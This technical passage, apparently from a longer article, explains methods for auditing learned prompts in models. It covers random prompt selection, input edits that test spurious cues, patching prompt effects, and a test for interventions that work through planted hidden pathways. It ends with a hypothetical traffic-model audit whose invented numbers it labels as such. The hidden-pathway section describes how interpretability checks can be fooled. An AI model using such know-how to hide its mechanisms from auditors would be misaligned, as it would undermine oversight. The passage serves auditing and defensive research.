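Holding the prompt fixed is useful when the prompt depends on the input, as it does with a memory pool. The size of the numbers can then affect the forecast by two routes: the backbone reads the numbers directly, and the pool retrieves a different prompt for them. Let $F(x, P)$ be the forecast for input $x$ with prompt $P$, and let $r(x)$ be the prompt that the pool retrieves. If $x$ holds city C's readings per hour and $\tilde x$ the same readings per five minutes, the auditor can compare three differences:

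$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= F(\tilde x, r(\tilde x)) - F(x, r(x)),\\
\text{without the prompt} &= F(\tilde x, r(x)) - F(x, r(x)),\\
\text{through the prompt} &= F(x, r(\tilde x)) - F(x, r(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the model forecasts 300 vehicles per hour for Saturday from $x$ and, converted back to the same unit, 1,100 from $\tilde x$. With the readings from $\tilde x$ and the prompt from $x$, it forecasts 350. With the readings from $x$ and the prompt from $\tilde x$, it forecasts 1,000. The total effect is 800, of which changing only the readings accounts for 50 and changing only the prompt accounts for 700. The remaining 50 appears only when both change.

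If a task has a single fixed prompt, $r(x)$ never changes, so the second route doesn't exist. The auditor can still make the same change to the input under two different prompts and see which prompt makes the output more sensitive to that change.

### Choosing prompts from a pool at random

If the choice of prompt matters, selecting prompts at random should make a model perform worse. Most tests of this come from continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks without returning to old data and tends to forget the earlier ones. The models in these tests are image classifiers with frozen backbones, not generative models.

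*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced L2P, an early method of this kind. A frozen encoder turns the image into a query, and the model uses the prompts whose keys are most similar to that query. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) points out that L2P trains its keys only to resemble the queries that select them. The keys therefore follow clusters of similar images, and training never adjusts them to reduce classification error.

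*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares this type of selection with random choice. The model was trained on CIFAR100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes. It processed each picture only once and received no signal when one task ended and the next began. It had a pool of ten prompts in each of three layers. The table lists averages and standard deviations over five random seeds.

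| Prompts per pool | Selection | Trained parameters | Accuracy during training (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | by similarity | 560,000 | 79.89 ± 2.14 | 82.12 ± 1.66 |
| 10 | random | 553,000 | 79.78 ± 2.03 | 81.85 ± 1.78 |
| 1 | none | 138,000 | 81.05 ± 2.18 | 82.38 ± 1.95 |

Random selection lowered the final accuracy by 0.27 points, much less than the variation between seeds. A single prompt did as well as ten.

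Park and colleagues also built a complete method around the single prompt, which reached 87.53%, compared with 80.98% for the best earlier method. Most of this gain depends on the method's classifier rather than the prompt, since the method reached only 82.37% with an ordinary linear classifier at the end of the network.

They also counted which prompts existing methods choose. L2P's choices had no visible connection to the picture's class. DualPrompt, which trains one prompt per task, chose the right one less than half of the time. Guessing among ten prompts would be right only 10% of the time, so DualPrompt's choices do contain information about the task. *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) found the same weakness on ImageNet-R, a set of pictures in unusual styles. DualPrompt's choices were all correct after the first task, when it had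 only one task's prompt to choose from, but fewer than half were correct after the tenth.

Other comparisons give different results on how much a pool helps. *OVOR* (2024) reports that one shared prompt beat L2P by 4.0 points and DualPrompt by 1.8 points on ImageNet-R, and ran about twice as fast because it needed no query. But *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* had reported that performance dropped significantly when a single prompt replaced the pool, which it attributed to forgetting. The rest of the training procedure may explain the difference. Park and colleagues found that their single-prompt model forgot little if each update ignored the classes missing from the current batch of pictures. Without this step, its final accuracy fell from 87.53% to 51.81%.

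How much the tasks differ probably matters too. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* found that a larger pool helped much more on five different image datasets than on CIFAR100, where the tasks largely shared the same prompts. *OVOR* notes that such benchmarks often assign classes to tasks at random, so a task has no meaning for a prompt to capture. Traffic datasets from different cities differ in meaningful ways. Unlike L2P's retrieval, UrbanDiT's softmax retrieval also lets the forecasting error train the keys. Its pools may therefore be more useful than these results suggest, and the test is needed before concluding that its prompt selection is irrelevant.

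The auditor must also decide whether to randomise prompt selection during training or only afterwards. If selection is random throughout training, as it seems to have been in Park and colleagues' test, all ten prompts are trained on similar data and become interchangeable. Such a test shows whether learned selection improves training. To test whether a finished model depends on its selection, the auditor must keep the trained prompts fixed and randomise only which ones are retrieved.

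Swapping prompts can have a small effect for more than one reason. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) trains a model with randomly chosen task prompts so that it answers correctly even with the wrong prompt. Swapping prompts in such a model would change little, although the prompts might still contain information about the task.

### Editing the input to test a cue

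To test whether a feature acts through the prompt, an auditor must identify a candidate feature and change it alone. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both steps for text classifiers. They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, without learned prompts, mainly on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three answers as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither).

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code. One such rule checks whether the second sentence contains a negation.
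2. The program removes faulty and duplicate rules, then keeps those that are linked to an answer in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this narrowed 625 proposals to 10.
3. A first screening looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual answer is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives that answer too often.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The rule itself confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
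5. If the edits lower the probability of the associated answer significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average, the cue counts as used.

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. These results were the same for all three random seeds. The table lists some of the cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated answer with and without the cue.

| Cue | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average change after the edit (points) | Used by |
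|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

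A strong link in the data doesn't mean that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof of this, but it is weak evidence. The average change of −7.4 points is larger than that of a cue that passed, and the rule applies to only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result. RoBERTa's results are more convincing because the three BERT cues rejected for RoBERTa had effects of less than 3 points.

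As a control, they ran the procedure on film reviews. Words such as "excellent" were strongly linked to positive reviews, but BERT used none of the 13 cues they could test. They consider this correct, since such words are part of what the task measures. However, an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will often substitute another positive word. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on one particular word, but it is little evidence of how BERT uses such words in general.

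On Civil Comments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability BERT assigned to the toxic label by 66.8 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this drop may well be the right response.

Ravuru and Srivastava also checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct answer. They often removed several cues from a text at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on each cue's effect. Traffic readings are easier to edit, because changing the unit doesn't change the pattern. Rules such as "the average reading is above 500" or "the grid has 400 cells" would be easy to generate and test in the same way.

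### Patching the effect of a prompt

Editing the input doesn't reveal where in the network a prompt acts. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied where written prompts act in three language models and three vision-language models. They did not test learned prompts, but their method needs only the model's internal vectors, so it would work for learned prompts too.

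One of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's six datasets contains 1,920 short stories, covering every combination of eight topics and eight emotions. They gave the models each story once with prompt A, "What topic is this text about?", and once with prompt B, "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, they recorded the internal vector at the last position of the input. Using some of the stories, they fitted a single map from the A vectors to the B vectors. They then ran the model on new stories with prompt A, replaced the vector in one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. If the model outputs the emotion, the map has reproduced the effect of prompt B.

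They compared five types of map, each more flexible than the one before:

- a shift, which adds the same vector to every story's vector
- a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling
- a rotation or reflection with separate scaling for each axis
- an affine map, which can also mix the dimensions freely
- a nonlinear map, computed by a small neural network

The shift accounted for the largest share of the difference between the two sets of vectors, and it was enough to steer the answers noticeably. But a shift moves all stories together and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so any grouping by topic remains. The affine map was the first that nearly reproduced the grouping by emotion, and it also improved the answers. The nonlinear map did best, but its lead over the affine map was smaller than the affine map's lead over separate scaling.

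This result fits the theory of learned prefixes. If a prefix receives nearly the same share of attention for every input, as Petrov and colleagues found, its effect within one attention layer is a uniform scaling and a shift. Such a prefix can't regroup inputs in the layer where it enters, so any regrouping must happen in later layers. An auditor who patches only the first layers could miss it.

The size of a change in the internal vectors is a poor guide to its importance. The largest changes occurred when prompt A was an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?" An auditor should therefore measure how a patch affects the output, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte did.

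They also inserted the real B vector instead of a mapped one, which shows the most that a patch at this point can achieve. Even the real vector can't fully replace prompt B, because the later layers still have access to prompt A at the earlier positions. In a traffic model that generates all readings together, no last position decides the answer, so the auditor would have to patch all the positions that hold data, at several steps between noise and forecast.

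### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is never active on normal inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A pathway consists of extra units of the form

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is an internal vector, $u$ a fixed direction and $b$ a threshold just above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test sentence. If that highest value is 3 and $b$ is 3.2, the unit is always off. A patch that raises $u \cdot x$ to 4 turns it on with a strength of 0.8, and the unit then pushes the model towards one of the answers. Because Liu and Chen know where the pathways are, they can switch them off. If the answer then flips back, the patch had worked through the pathway.

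One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The other was to choose "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions and paid special attention to distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction in the internal vectors that carries a feature such as gender. The researcher swaps the part of the vector along that direction between two sentences and checks whether the answer changes.

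DAS often found the hidden pathways instead. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on pathways that pushed individual neurons beyond their normal range. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in the smallest model, but between 17% and 76% in the others. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry most of the real signal, it still changed the pronoun in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through the planted pathways.

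The usual check is to measure how far the patched vector is from normal ones. Here it did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, because the misleading patches tended to be closer to normal vectors than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen propose a test of what happens afterwards. They run the patched model again and keep every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. They then calculate

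$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{margin before} - \text{margin after}\big)}{\text{typical normal margin}},$$

where the margin is the lead of the chosen answer over the other one. If limiting the neurons cuts the margin from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 3, HPC is 1. A high value means that the answer depended on abnormal activity.

When a pathway pushed neurons out of their normal range, this test ranked a misleading success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time (chance is 50%). When every neuron stayed in its normal range and only their combination was unusual, it did so only 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped in some cases, but not reliably.

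The planted pathways show that an intervention can mislead in this way, but not how often this happens in practice. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on abnormal activity. The exception was the restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. The low rates elsewhere don't show that such cases are rare, because the measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual.

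When auditing prompts, it is therefore safer to swap prompts the model retrieved itself than to use gradient descent to search for one that changes the forecast, because the search may find a route that the model never uses. Even an ordinary swap can pair an input with a prompt that never occurs with it, so the HPC test is worth running on swaps too. Liu and Chen applied the test to choices between two answers, so a traffic model would need a similar yes-or-no question, such as whether Saturday is busy.

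Training a prompt for a frozen backbone also searches by gradient descent, so the learned prompt might work through parts of the backbone that ordinary text never activates. Liu and Chen didn't test whether this happens.

### A worked audit of a traffic generator

The following proposed audit combines these methods. Nobody has carried it out, and all its numbers are invented. It examines a traffic model that has memory pools, like the one Yuan and colleagues built, and is trained on eight cities. City C, a resort with hourly counts, is not in the training data.

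Before auditing the real model, the auditor trains two smaller copies to check that the audit works. The auditor plants two shortcuts in the first copy's training. All office towns report vehicle counts per hour while all resorts report them per five minutes, and the masks always hide half of the readings. The auditor trains the second copy on every city in both units, with masks that hide anywhere from 5% to 80% of the readings. A useful audit has to fail the first copy and pass the second. Every comparison starts from the same random noise and averages 20 forecasts, and the auditor converts all forecasts to vehicles per hour.

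1. **Log the retrieval weights.** For each city, average the weight $\bar\alpha_i$ of every pool entry. The overlap between two cities is $\sum_i \min(\bar\alpha_i, \bar\alpha'_i)$, which is 1 if they use the pool identically and 0 if they share no entries. Different overlaps rule out the explanation that the pool returns much the same prompt for every city.

2. **Guess the dataset from the prompt.** Train a classifier to name the city from the retrieved prompt. Train another that sees only the weekly rhythm, with each week divided by its own average. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If the prompts reveal much more than the rhythms do, the prompts can't differ merely because the cities have different rhythms.

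3. **Rescale the input.** Divide C's readings by twelve and compare the forecasts for Saturday, when the true figure is 1,100 vehicles per hour. A large improvement rules out the explanation that C's Saturdays are simply unpredictable. Real five-minute counts are whole numbers, so the auditor should repeat the test with each fraction replaced by a random whole number that has the same average. Rescaling once more with the original prompt held fixed shows whether the backbone reads the unit directly.

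4. **Swap the retrieved prompts.** Give C's readings a prompt from A, which has the same unit but a different rhythm, and then one from B, which has the same rhythm but a different unit. As a control, use a prompt from another week in C. This step rules out two explanations: that the model ignores what the prompt says about the unit, and that any foreign prompt disturbs the forecast.

5. **Try unseen masks.** Hide half of the readings, then restore most of them so that only a tenth remain hidden. Compare the errors on that tenth both times. The second task is easier because the model has more information, so a larger error can't be due to difficulty.

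6. **Compare errors on the held-out city.** Measure the mean absolute error on C before and after rescaling, and the error of the same kind of model trained on C. This rules out the possibility that the unit changes the forecasts without making them less accurate.

| Step | Copy with the shortcuts: fails | Copy without them: passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overlap of C with A / with B | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
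| 2. City guessed from the prompt / from the rhythm | 95% / 55% | 57% / 55% |
| 3. Saturday forecast before / after rescaling | 300 / 1,100 | 1,080 / 1,090 |
| 3. The same rescaling with the original prompt | 350 | 1,085 |
| 4. Saturday forecast with a prompt from A / B / another week in C | 290 / 1,000 / 310 | 500 / 1,060 / 1,075 |
| 5. Error with half hidden / with a tenth hidden | 60 / 95 | 60 / 45 |
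| 6. Error on C before / after rescaling / trained on C | 240 / 90 / 80 | 95 / 94 / 80 |

The swaps in step 4 are the clearest evidence because the first copy's forecast follows the unit of the city that supplied the prompt, while the second copy's follows that city's rhythm. A single swap between A and B could not distinguish these cases, since the two cities differ in both unit and rhythm.

In step 6, the cue explains (240 − 90) / (240 − 80), or 94%, of the first copy's avoidable error. For the second copy it explains 1 / 15, or 7%, but the errors differ by only one vehicle, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

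The real model may give a mixed result. If the classifier can predict the city from the prompt but the swaps change nothing, the prompt contains the information but the model doesn't use it for these forecasts. If rescaling changes the forecast just as much with the original prompt, the backbone reads the unit directly, and retraining the pool alone won't remove the shortcut.

If neither rescaling nor swapping improves a bad forecast for C, the auditor needs another candidate cue, such as the time between readings or the dimensions of the grid. Each candidate needs its own version of step 3 and its own planted copy, so a thorough audit takes a lot of work. It therefore makes sense to start with the cues that would also differ in the cities where people plan to use the model.
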